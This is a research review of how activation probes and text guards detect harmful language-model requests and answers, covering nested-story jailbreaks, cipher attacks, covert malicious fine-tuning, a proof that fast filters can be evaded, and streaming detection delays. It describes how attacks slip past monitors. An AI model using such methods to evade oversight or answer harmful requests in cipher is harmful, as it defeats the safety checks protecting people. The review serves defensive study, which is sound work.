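The models' own refusals stopped between 18% and 39% of these attempts. A good text guard on the request was enough to catch the fixed templates, which may well have been in its training data. Across all 12 attacks on Mistral-7B, the guard let through 9% of attempts and the answer monitor let through 10%. Monitoring the answer helped most with nested stories and with attacks spread over several turns, where no single passage of the request may look dangerous. Nested stories were also the hardest disguise for the answer monitor. The model writes its answer as a story too, and the monitor needed about 86 tokens on average to flag it, compared with 18 to 33 for most attacks.

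It is unclear how much the activations contributed to this success. Without the judge, false positives on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. The researchers don't report how many attacks the activation score would stop alone. The judge reads text, including the answer, so the table is good evidence for checking the answer but weaker evidence for using a probe to do so.

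Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, get a similar result without reading activations. They noticed that models sometimes add a disclaimer after writing something harmful. Their method pauses at a random 20% of the answer's tokens, appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text, and measures the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" as the continuation. If the probability is high, the method stops the answer. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to widen the difference in this probability between harmful and harmless answers, but used the original model to write the answers.

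Qwen2.5-7B withstood 99.6% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench but an average of only 31.0% under seven jailbreaks. With the check in place, the average rose to 95.1%. On Mistral-7B it rose from 12.3% to 98.2%. The measurement separated harmful from harmless answers better during writing than after the answer was complete. A story that describes the synthesis for three paragraphs and ends with a funeral may look fairly harmless by its last token, the same difficulty Doda found at the end of a prompt.

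### Harm without harmful wording

A conversation can be harmful even when neither side says anything that looks dangerous. Suppose a user writes that they stopped taking their tablets last month, feel wonderful, and see no reason to tell the doctor. The assistant replies that the user knows their own body best. A detector of dangerous subject matter would flag neither message, because the harm comes from the reply encouraging the user to stay off their medication without telling the doctor.

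The monitor in *AERIC* targets this case. It reads one layer of the guarded model at each answer token and adds up three linear scores:

g = f − αc + βr

The score f estimates whether harmful content will begin within the next few tokens. The researchers trained it on answers marked where the harm starts. The score c estimates whether the answer is supportive or cautious, and it lowers the total so that an emotional but sensible reply doesn't trigger an alarm. For r, they subtracted a summary of the prompt's activations from the answer's and trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so r depends on how the answer departs from the request. The constants α and β set the weights, and a moving average smooths the total. Together, the three scores have 387 trained parameters.

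The monitor f was trained mostly on explicit harm, and none of its harmful training examples came from subtle dialogues. To test whether it would transfer, the researchers scored 1,094 examples from DiaSafety, a set of dialogue replies whose safety often depends on context, and 550 from Harmful Advice, a set of personal advice. They report the AUROC.

| Detector | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
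| Activation monitor on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Activation monitor on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.490 | 0.371 |

The activation monitor ranked first on both sets, but only just ahead of the best text guard, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its AUROC of about 0.71 on DiaSafety is far too low for blocking. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, f alone gave an AUROC of 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding c raised it to 0.843, and then adding r raised it to 0.858. This suggests that recognising cautious advice helped more than comparing the answer with the prompt, at least on this set.

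The paper also reports a live test of the monitor on plainly harmful requests. Within 64 tokens, it flagged 64% of the HarmBench requests on Qwen3-8B, while the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 11%. This gap may overstate the advantage of reading activations, because the measure counts any flag as a success, even if the model was refusing. If Qwen3-8B refused most of these requests, a detector of harmful answers should have stayed below the threshold. The monitor had already flagged 57.5% of the requests by the eighth answer token, when very few answers can contain anything harmful, so it was probably detecting the request through the answer's activations. That is useful, but a request probe could have done it before the first token.

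The DiaSafety and Harmful Advice scores come from the end of a single reply, so they don't measure harm that builds up over a conversation. Liu, He and colleagues tested their combined detector on dialogues that spread a harmful aim over several turns, and it separated them from harmless dialogues with 97.0% accuracy. However, the harmless dialogues came from a different collection, so differences in style could account for much of that accuracy.

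### The comparison nobody has run

None of these studies compares a request probe, a generation probe and the model's own refusals on the same disguised requests. The *TrajGuard* experiments come closest, but they check the request with text guards instead of probes, and their detector on the answer also relies on a text judge.

| Study and disguise | Model's own refusals | Detector on the request | Detector on the answer |
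|---|---|---|---|
| Doda, jailbreak templates | Not measured | Last-token probe flagged 64% to 87%, whole-prompt model 97% to 98% | None |
| Liu, He and colleagues, fictional and role-play phrases | Fell by 41% | Middle-layer probe fell by 6% | None |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, stories within stories | Stopped 22% | Text guards stopped 40% and 66% | Activation monitor with judge stopped 86% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues, seven jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B | Stopped 31% | None | Disclaimer check stopped 95% |
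| *AERIC*, subtly harmful replies | Not measured | None | Activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 |

In the rows for the two jailbreak defences, the share stopped includes attempts that the model would have refused without any detector.

A fair comparison would let one model answer every disguised request without a detector intervening, then score the saved exchanges with each method. Every exchange would need separate labels for the request and the answer. The request probe would have to use the whole request, or the experiment would mostly repeat Doda's result. Both probes should be trained on the same exchanges, with thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

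The test would also need harmless requests in the same disguises, such as a deathbed scene in which the old chemist dictates a recipe for soap. Without them, the test could not distinguish a probe that recognises deathbed scenes from one that recognises nerve agents. Much of the material already exists. Doda has 900 disguised prompts for each of three open models, and letting those models answer them would show whether each missed request led to a refusal or a synthesis route.

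## Requests and answers written in cipher

Unlike role play and nested stories, a cipher hides the words of a harmful request. A question about nerve agents, for example, could reach the model as a string of digits or scrambled letters. A text classifier that cannot read the cipher gets almost no information about the request. A probe may do better because it reads the activations of the target model, which has to understand the message for the attack to work. The size of this advantage depends on when the model works out what the message means, if it ever does.

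### When the meaning becomes available

The model cannot decode some ciphers. If a request about a nerve agent is written in one of them, the model's activations hold information about the odd characters, and perhaps show that they look encoded, but hold nothing about the nerve agent. A probe therefore has no harm to detect in the request or in the answer. This matters little to the operator, because the model also cannot answer a question it cannot read.

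If the cipher is easier, or the model has practised it, the model may decode the request while reading it. During the prompt pass, its layers turn the scrambled letters into a meaning, much as they do for a sentence in a foreign language. By the end of the request, the activations hold information about the question itself, so a request probe could flag it before the answer begins. A generation probe could flag it too, because attention carries the decoded meaning forward. Probes are most useful if the model also answers in the same cipher, because a text classifier then has no readable text in either the request or the answer.

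Other messages may be too hard to decode in a single pass but manageable if the model writes out the plain text piece by piece. The activations at the end of the request may then encode little more than the type of cipher. A request probe should miss the harm, but a generation probe or an output-only classifier should detect it as the plain text appears. If the model decodes the message in a separate reasoning stage before the answer, the detector has to cover that stage too. A model that can run code could also decode the message with a program, and the plain text would then appear in the program's output, after the request probe has run.

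An attacker might send a request in cipher and tell the model to reply in cipher without ever writing the plain text. This works if the model can decode the request as it reads, but a model that has to write out the plain text to decode it won't understand the question.

The table sets out what each placement should detect, and whether an experiment with probes has isolated that situation.

| What the model does | Probe on the request | Probe on the answer |
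|---|---|---|
| Cannot decode the message | No harm to detect (tested) | No harm to detect, and no useful answer (not tested separately) |
| Decodes while reading | Harm detectable before the answer starts (tested, after fine-tuning on the cipher) | Harm detectable from the first token (not tested separately) |
| Decodes by writing the plain text out | Little or no harm to detect (not tested) | Harm detectable once the plain text appears (not tested) |

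Real cases will not always fit one row. For example, a model may decode two words of a message while reading it but need to write out the rest.

### Ciphers the model cannot read

Kwon, whose main study concerned prefill attacks, also ran an exploratory test on altered prompts. The request probe kept its signal when the request used role play or a change of tense, but the signal collapsed under heavy encodings that the models could not decode, such as byte codes and reversed text. Kwon gives no detection rates for this test.

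Larger models can read more encodings, but this blind spot did not shrink steadily with model size in a test at three sizes, contrary to the prediction Kwon had registered in advance. The results for individual encodings did not compare well across models, so the test is weak evidence about any particular cipher. But it counts against assuming that scale alone will make request probes work on encoded prompts.

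*OMNIGUARD* (2025) reports results for a similar classifier, which reads a model's activations on the request from layers where the same content produces similar activations in different languages. Its average accuracy was 86.22% over 53 natural languages and 73.06% over 20 ciphers. The cipher average could reflect mediocre accuracy on every cipher, or good accuracy on some and guessing on the rest. For example, if half the test prompts were harmful and the model could read about 13 of the ciphers, the classifier would average about 73% by matching its natural-language average on those and guessing on the others.

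### Teaching a model a cipher

An attacker can also teach a model a new cipher. Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own examples. In an attack called covert malicious fine-tuning, the customer first trains the model on harmless conversations in a cipher, then on harmful questions and answers written only in that cipher. A filter that checks the training data does not flag the harmful examples. The fine-tuned model still refuses harmful questions in English but answers them in the cipher.

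*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark for defences against this attack. The researchers attacked seven copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different cipher. Three of the ciphers scramble the alphabet, one turns letters into numbers, one uses a grid of letters, and two hide each word of the message in a line of innocent verse. They also fine-tuned other copies for harmless purposes, such as answering questions about proteins.

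The researchers could not make the attack work on small models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because these reasoned too poorly in cipher. They also tried two more secure ciphers but dropped both, since even the 70-billion-parameter model could not write harmful answers in them after fine-tuning. The ciphers in the benchmark are therefore fairly simple.

The defence was a single linear probe on the last token's activation at layer 32. The researchers trained it on activations from many fine-tuned copies, covering four of the ciphers, and held out the other three for testing. They compared it with three monitors that read text: OpenAI's moderation service, a Claude model instructed to watch for encoded messages, and the fine-tuned model itself, asked to judge its own input. The table gives each monitor's accuracy on encoded harmful prompts.

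| Cipher | In the probe's training data | Probe | Fine-tuned model judging its input | Claude as monitor | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to numbers | Yes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| First scrambled alphabet | Yes | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Second scrambled alphabet | Yes | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Third scrambled alphabet | No | 0.968 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
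| First word-hiding verse | Yes | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Second word-hiding verse | No | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.807 | 0.002 |
| Letter grid | No | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The moderation service was useless, as expected, because it can't decode the text. The probe's advantage over Claude comes entirely from the two verse schemes, where the text looks like harmless poetry. Claude equalled or beat the probe on all five ciphers that change individual letters.

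### Harm or just encoding?

These accuracies look better than they are, because every encoded prompt in the test was harmful. The researchers included no harmless ones because they had not defined harmless use of an attacker's fine-tuned model. A rule that flagged anything encoded would have scored 1.000 in every row. The Claude monitor's instructions came close to such a rule, since they listed an encoded message as an example of unsafe content and told the model to mark doubtful cases as unsafe.

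A provider might accept blocking every encoded message from a customer who has secretly taught a model a cipher, since that customer probably intends harm and the blocking would do little damage. The same policy would work badly on an ordinary assistant, where programmers paste byte-encoded data all day. CIFR also can't show whether the probe detected harm inside the cipher or only the cipher.

The researchers first trained a probe on plain text alone, and it had limited ability to detect harmful prompts in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. The researchers conclude that the probe learns a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the encoding. But the same improvement would appear if the first encoded examples, all of them harmful, taught the probe that encoded text is harmful.

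In another experiment, the researchers fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for about 100 directions and above chance until around 300. This result doesn't settle whether the harm explanation is right. The model might represent harm along many directions, but encoded and ordinary text probably differ along many directions too.

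They then pushed the model's activations along some of these directions as it answered a plain request about hacking, and a large enough push made it comply. If a direction encoded harm, pushing one way should weaken refusal and pushing the other way should strengthen it. In the published examples for the first direction, a large push either way made the model comply, which suggests that the intervention disrupted refusal generally.

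The paper is also unclear about what the probe reads. It describes collecting last-token activations for "each prompt (and completion)", but its training algorithm lists only prompts. The probe may have read the last token of the prompt, which would make it a request probe, or the last token of the completion, in which case it could flag the answer only after the model had finished writing. Either way, CIFR did not test a probe that scores the answer while the model writes it.

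### The same probes before and after the model learns the cipher

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a training objective meant to stop probes from reacting to isolated keywords, but it also reports a test that comes closer to separating harm from encoding. The test used probes trained only on plain text to detect requests for help with biological weapons, so they had no chance to learn that encoding is a sign of harm.

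They encoded the test prompts with five ciphers and ran the probes on an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Then they fine-tuned the model on each cipher, using everyday chat conversations with both sides encoded and some worked examples of the encoding, and ran the same probes again without retraining them. The table shows the AUROC of their preferred probe.

| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
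|---|---|---|
| Letters to numbers | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letter grid | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Scrambled alphabet | 0.615 | 0.987 |
| First scheme that reorders letters within words | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Second scheme that reorders letters within words | 0.642 | 0.989 |

Without a cipher, the AUROC was 0.999. The paper's headline figure for ciphers, 98.85%, came from a probe that used the softmax-weighted training Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced. The new probe scored slightly higher on the same cipher, at 98.94%.

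The results in the first column are what one would expect from a model that cannot decode the cipher, and those in the second are what one would expect from a model that decodes it while reading. The probes stayed the same, so the change came from the model alone. This is the best available evidence that a harm signal learned from plain text reappears in roughly the same form once a model can read a cipher.

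Across four probe designs and five ciphers, all 20 values in the first column lay between 0.57 and 0.67. A weak signal therefore remained, and the researchers' description of the column as near chance is slightly too harsh. The signal was strongest on average for one of the reordering schemes, which keep all of a word's letters inside the word. The unmodified model may have recognised a few words. The signal could also come from something unrelated to meaning, such as differences in length between harmful and harmless texts.

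According to the appendix, the cipher applied to the text of the user's turns. The paper does not specify whether the test exchanges also contained answers. If they had contained plain-text answers, a probe trained on plain text should have detected the harm in them even before the model learned the cipher, and the first column would be far above 0.6. The test therefore probably included no readable answers, so in the comparison between placements it is evidence about the request. The harmless texts were presumably in cipher too, since the description of the encoding makes no exception for them, but the paper does not state this directly.

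The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 0.1% on plain text to between 1.1% and 2.9% on the ciphers. The AUROCs are also of little use for judging live blocking. He and colleagues report detection at a false-positive rate of 1% in their plain-text experiments, but not for the ciphers.

Another doubt is that He and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a size the CIFR researchers found too weak for the attack, and did not measure whether it could give useful harmful answers in cipher. Recognising that a message concerns weaponising a pathogen is easier than explaining how to do it. If that holds generally, then as models improved, a request probe would work on enciphered requests before the models could give attackers useful answers. That would help the defender, but a test on one small model can't establish it.

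Foreign languages offer a similar test without fine-tuning, because the model can already read them. He and colleagues trained a probe only on English exchanges and reached an AUROC of 0.9988 on English and 0.9966 on other languages. Adding other languages to the training data, while keeping the total amount constant, raised the AUROC on other languages only to 0.9974.

### Why plain-text training failed on one benchmark and worked on another

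The two studies seem to conflict. CIFR's probe did poorly on ciphers after training on plain text, while He and colleagues' probes did well. Both teams' models had learned the ciphers, so a failure to decode them doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of metric probably explains part of the difference in results. CIFR's accuracy depends on a threshold, and AUROC does not. If encoding lowered every score, so that harmful encoded prompts got 0.3 and harmless ones 0.05, the AUROC would be 1, but a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would detect none of the harmful prompts. CIFR's encoded prompts were all harmful, so its accuracy on them is the true-positive rate, which a general fall in scores would greatly reduce.

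The fine-tuning could also matter. In CIFR, the last stage of training taught the model to answer harmful questions in cipher. That might have moved its activations on these questions away from those on plain harmful requests, which it still refused. He and colleagues used ordinary chat conversations and had no stage devoted to harmful answers, so the two kinds of activation may have stayed closer together.

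The probes also differed. CIFR's read one layer at the last token and had to recognise many kinds of harm. The other team's read all layers, pooled its scores over many tokens, and covered only biological weapons. Doda found that a last-token probe does badly when a jailbreak template surrounds a plain request, and an unfamiliar string of characters at the end of a prompt may cause the same problem. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

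If the threshold is the main problem, an operator can't simply attach a plain-text probe to a fine-tuned model, even though the probe's rankings are good. The operator would need harmful and harmless encoded examples to choose a new threshold, and would not have them for a cipher that an attacker invented. A threshold chosen on several other ciphers might work instead. CIFR's gains from adding more cipher families to the training data are mild evidence for this.

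Attackers who adapt to a probe can degrade it, and neither study tested its probes against such attackers.

### What a weak filter cannot recognise

A mathematical argument suggests that some disguises will always defeat a fast prompt filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and an equally fast source of malicious prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter significantly faster than the model can tell these malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

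The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only by carrying out a long series of steps in order. The classic version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known way to get there without the primes is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat t times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's author knows p and q and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

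Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver starts from 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and ends at 16. The puzzle's author knows p and q, so they can divide 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and compute 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the author can still find the answer quickly, while everyone else needs t squarings.

An attacker encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted request looks like random bits, and so does the puzzle after some further processing. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose between equally good words. The attacker gives it the bits of the encrypted request and the puzzle instead, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt. If each word offers one bit of choice on average, a 100-character request stored at eight bits a character takes at least 800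 words of cover text, plus the space for the puzzle. The language model in the proof recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

If the model also shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key of its own, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual mathematical standard for a feasible computation) can detect the malicious prompts, even if the filter is slower than the model.

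No current model is known to behave like the one in the proof. Ball and colleagues grant that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often come before real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. Their warning is fair for the long run, but in the CIFR experiment fine-tuning could not teach a 70-billion-parameter model even the two more secure ciphers, which suggests that in 2025 real models were still far from behaving like the one in the proof.

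### How far the theorem reaches probes

Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's internals, and a probe reads those internals. If the model decodes the message while reading the prompt, the probe runs after the decoding is done. The detector takes as long as the prompt pass plus one dot product, so it is not faster than the computation that reads the message, and the theorem doesn't apply. The probe can still fail, because the decoded meaning has to lie along a direction that the probe has learned. The results of He and colleagues suggest that the meaning did lie along such a direction for five simple ciphers.

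The model may instead have to decode a request while writing its answer. The prompt pass can run only as many steps in sequence as the model's layers allow, so it can't finish a puzzle that needs a million squarings in order. The model would have to work on the puzzle over many generated tokens, and the solution would not yet exist in its activations at the end of the request. The proof about fast filters should also cover a request probe, because it depends on how long the detector runs and not on whether it reads text or activations, though the paper doesn't discuss probes. The proof doesn't cover a generation probe, which keeps reading as the model works and could still detect the solution when it appears.

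The paper's second result concerns a model that hides a harmful message in its answers, and a detector that reads both the prompt and the answer, possibly with more computing time than the model. Under the same kind of assumption, no efficient detector can tell these answers from safe ones. A probe on the answer has an advantage here over a text classifier, because the model has to process the message in order to hide it. But a probe might not be able to use that advantage, since a model built to deceive might represent the message in a form unlike any training example.

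For ordinary ciphers, the row of the table that most needs an experiment is decoding by writing, where the two placements should differ most. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a design that would need only small changes. It puts each request through 19 exactly reversible transformations, of which 12 recode bytes or characters, two reorder the text and five change how the characters look. A fixed sentence tells the model which encoding it is reading, and a control condition puts plain text after the same sentence to separate the sentence's effect from the encoding's.

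The design deliberately leaves out any instruction to decode. An extra condition could tell the model to write out the plain text first, using both harmless and harmful encoded requests. The experiment would record the request probe's score and the token at which a generation probe first crosses its threshold. That token's position matters because the decoded question would make the harm readable to a generation probe before the model begins to write the synthesis route.

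## How soon an answer can be stopped, and what the delay costs

If the kitchen chemist's disguise gets past the request probe, the model starts to write out the synthesis route. A generation probe can still detect this, but only after a few tokens, and by then the user may have read the first steps. Discussions of this problem usually use "latency" for four different effects. The user may wait longer for the first word. The system may hold back finished text until a detector has checked it. Harmful tokens may reach the user before the detector flags them. The operator also pays for the detector's computation.

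### What each placement costs

In the table, a buffer means that the software holds back the newest few tokens and releases each one only after the detector has scored some of the tokens that follow it.

| Placement | Wait before the first word | Text held back | Harmful text shown before a flag | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request probe | Almost none, unless a borderline score calls for a slower check | None | None if it flags, the whole answer if it misses | Tiny |
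| Generation probe, text shown at once | None | None | Everything between the start of the harm and the flag | Tiny |
| Generation probe with a buffer | The length of the buffer | The newest few tokens | None, if the flag comes before the buffer releases the harm | Tiny |
| Separate model that follows the answer | Depends on the buffer, as with a probe | Depends on the buffer | Depends on the buffer | A second model running on every token |
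| Whole-answer check before release | The whole answer and the check | All of it | None | One pass of a second model |
| Whole-answer check after display | None | None | The whole answer | One pass of a second model |

A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses the model's activations, and it has hardly any weights of its own to fetch from memory. A separate guard model is slow mainly because the graphics card has to fetch its weights. When the card writes an answer for a single user, it fetches all of the model's weights for every token and does only about one operation per byte fetched, so it spends most of its time fetching.

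*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) measured the delay with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model suited to a personal computer. The model alone needed about 3.0 milliseconds per token. A probe increased this time by 1.6%, and a guard model of the same size increased it by 85.9%. The model takes about 1.5 seconds to write a 500-token answer. The guard adds roughly 1.3 seconds to that, and the probe adds 0.02 seconds. The guard also needs about 2 gigabytes of extra memory, while the probe needs 6 megabytes. These differences would change at a company that guards a large model with a much smaller one, or that serves many users in a single batch.

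At that larger scale, *PGuard* (2026), from the Alibaba group that built Kelp, reports that a detector on activations slowed a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.82% to 2.26%. Keeping the slowdown this low took some engineering, because a badly placed step can make the whole batch wait while the graphics card passes a score to the main processor. Most of the overhead came from the prompt. The model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, but each value of a running average depends on the one before it. The researchers rewrote the average as a matrix multiplication so the card could compute it for many tokens at once.

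If an operator runs a guard on separate hardware, one token behind the model, and the guard is at least as fast as the model, the user waits for at most one extra token. The operator still pays to run the guard. Guards that can only judge a complete text need more computation, because they have to reread the answer at every check. Checking a 500-token answer every 50 tokens means processing 50 + 100 + … + 500 = 2,750 tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that the running time of such a guard grows much faster than the length of the answer, while that of a streaming version grows almost in proportion to it.

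### How smoothing delays the flag

The averaging that keeps one stray score from stopping an answer also takes time to respond to real harm. Suppose the system updates an exponential average s with a weight of 0.1 on each new score z:

s(t) = 0.9 × s(t−1) + 0.1 × z(t)

The model has been writing harmlessly, with s steady at −4. Then the synthesis route begins, and every token from there on scores +4. After n harmful tokens the average is

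s = 4 − 8 × 0.9ⁿ

The average is −0.25 after six tokens and 0.17 after seven, so a threshold of 0 gives a delay of seven tokens. A threshold of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, gives a delay of 14 tokens, because the average is 1.97 after 13 tokens and 2.17 after 14. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, an assumed but reasonable speed, the two delays are 0.14 and 0.28 seconds.

A buffer can hide this delay. If the software always holds back the newest 14 tokens, the buffer contains exactly the 14 harmful ones at the moment of the flag. The software deletes them, and the user never sees any part of the route. Users with harmless requests see the first word 0.28 seconds later, after which the text arrives at its normal speed. The answer doesn't finish any later, since the software can release the last 14 tokens together once the model stops.

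The right buffer length is hard to know in advance because the delay depends on the text before the harmful passage. If a harmless opening had lowered the average to −8, crossing the two thresholds would take 11 and 18 tokens instead of 7 and 14, and a buffer of 14 would let four harmful tokens through at the higher threshold. Raising the weight to 0.2 cuts the original delays to 4 and 7 tokens but doubles the effect of a stray high score. If only the last four tokens of the answer are harmful, the average reaches just −1.25, which is below both thresholds, so the answer is never flagged and a longer buffer would not help.

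Other settings also add delay. To save computation, *PGuard* can report a score only every few tokens, which adds up to nine tokens of delay at an interval of ten. Its averaging versions still update their running summary at every token, so they don't lose the evidence from the tokens in between. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Li and Xue also tried rules that require several high scores before a flag, and a warm-up period with a higher threshold so that a reasoning model's first tokens don't trigger a flag too easily. Any harm in those tokens has to clear the higher threshold to be flagged.

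### Holding text back or withdrawing it

*From Judgment to Interference*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, describes two bad options for an operator who checks whole answers. If the system shows the answer as the model writes it, users can see harmful text before the system withdraws it. If the system holds the answer until the check is complete, every user waits. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait ten seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing any of a 500-token answer. Li and Xue found that a guard that read finished answers took 0.45 to 0.60 seconds, one that checked the answer as the model wrote it added 40 to 54 milliseconds, and the probe added about 0.1 milliseconds.

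Withdrawing text after it has been displayed gives only limited protection. A person reads perhaps four words a second, so someone who sees 14 harmful tokens for a quarter of a second has probably read very few of them. But a user who wants the synthesis route can record the screen or receive the answer through a program, and deleting the text from the page won't remove that copy. In a voice conversation, the system can't take back a spoken word. For dangerous instructions, an operator should therefore count every released token as delivered.

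Checking in chunks is a compromise between these options. The system holds back, say, 100 tokens, checks them together and releases them together, so at 50 tokens a second the text arrives in bursts two seconds apart. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that this protects the user only if each chunk is checked before it is released. Their detector checks every token before release, which reduces the wait to almost nothing, but harmful text can still get out. If a detector needs seven harmful tokens before its score crosses the threshold, a system that releases each token as soon as it passes will already have released six of them. Preventing this requires a buffer as long as the detector's delay.

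OpenAI's safeguard for GPT-6 Astra pauses the stream only when its activation classifiers flag an answer as suspicious. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it resume. If 5.5% of answers paused, which is the share that Anthropic's probe escalates, and each check took half a second, the average delay would be about 0.03 seconds. The few users whose answers paused would notice a gap in the middle of a sentence. The scheme keeps harmful text from the user only if the classifiers flag the answer before that text is generated, or if a buffer holds the text back until they do.

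### Why detectors trained on finished answers stop late

How soon a detector can react depends partly on what it was trained to judge. Li, Sheng and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on complete answers learns to judge complete meanings, so it treats a half-written answer as if it were finished and becomes reliable only as the text nears its end. Li and colleagues, who developed Kelp, make a similar point about detectors that read activations. Training these detectors only on the last token teaches them to be right at the end but doesn't constrain their earlier scores.

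Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label on every word, to train a detector for unfinished text. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a separate text model on this dataset. The resulting Streaming Content Monitor scores each token as it arrives and stops the answer after a set number of harmful ones. It is not a probe, because it doesn't use the protected model's activations.

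During training the monitor also has a second output that judges the whole answer, and a penalty that ties the two together. If c is the score for the whole answer and m the highest score on any token, the penalty is

−log(1 − c + c × m)

When the whole-answer score is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If some token reaches 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. This trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score when the whole answer scores high, so it learns to use an unfinished passage as a sign of what will follow.

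The experiments only partly support the explanation about late stopping. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete answers, when run on growing fragments, still caught 98.4% of harmful answers but also flagged 37% of harmless ones. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size caught 97.2% and flagged 2.3%. In this test, the classifier trained on complete answers went wrong by flagging harmless fragments, not by waiting too long and missing harm. The problem was worse in larger models than in smaller ones.

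Other researchers try to teach a detector where the harm starts without paying people to mark it. Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's streaming version to look for the first unsafe token in each harmful training answer. It found one in 88.4% of them, and the researchers labelled everything before that token as harmless. Wei and colleagues use the detector's own scores from the previous round of training. If a harmful answer's four tokens scored 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, half the total rise had happened by the third token and all of it by the fourth, which gives the profile 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The next round's targets mix this profile with a label of 1 on every token, and the profile's share increases during training. If the detector's early scores put the onset in the wrong place, later rounds may train it to repeat the mistake.

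### Measured earliness

The Streaming Content Monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers in its test set within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average it stopped them after 18%. Harmful answers to harmful requests in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, which is enough for several steps of a procedure. The 18% average doesn't measure delay, because it leaves out where the harm began. About 46% of the sentences in these answers are harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly, so harm probably often begins in the first two or three sentences.

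Li and Xue report that their probe interrupted about 92% of unsafe answers within the first 20% of tokens on their in-house Chinese data. Most of the other 8% disguised words with homophones or masked characters, and became recognisably unsafe only near the end. They tuned the trigger on the benchmark itself, choosing from about 20,000 combinations of settings, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. The system could intervene well before the user sees the response, as they claim, only if the output were buffered, because the first fifth of an answer at their 1,024-token limit is about 205 tokens.

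*PGuard* reports the earliest flags, with 86.3% of the unsafe answers it detected flagged in the first 10% of tokens. That figure excludes unsafe answers the detector missed, and the analysis scored every token instead of every tenth one. The tested versions of the detector also carry a summary of the request into the answer. A flag on the third token of an answer may therefore be a delayed response to the request, as the early flags in *AERIC* probably were.

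Zibakhsh and colleagues measured delay more directly. They used 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, and set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of a set of harmless answers. Their own detector, ToRA, is a compromise between a probe and a guard. It reuses the protected model's weights and stored computations, adds small trained adjustments to the top 14 layers, and runs alongside the model as a second row in the same calculation.

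| Detector | Added time per token | Detected, 5% false alarms | Median delay | Detected, 1% false alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe (probe) | 1.6% | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA (shared layers, adjusted) | 3.5% | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming (separate model) | 85.9% | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |

A stricter threshold lengthened every delay, as in the smoothing example. Even the longest delay, 17 tokens, lasts about a third of a second at 50 tokens a second, and a buffer could easily hide it. The missed answers are a much larger problem. At the 1% setting, the probe never flagged more than half of the unsafe answers, and 1% is still ten times the rate that Anthropic allows. These results come from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so larger models, which have richer activations, may do better.

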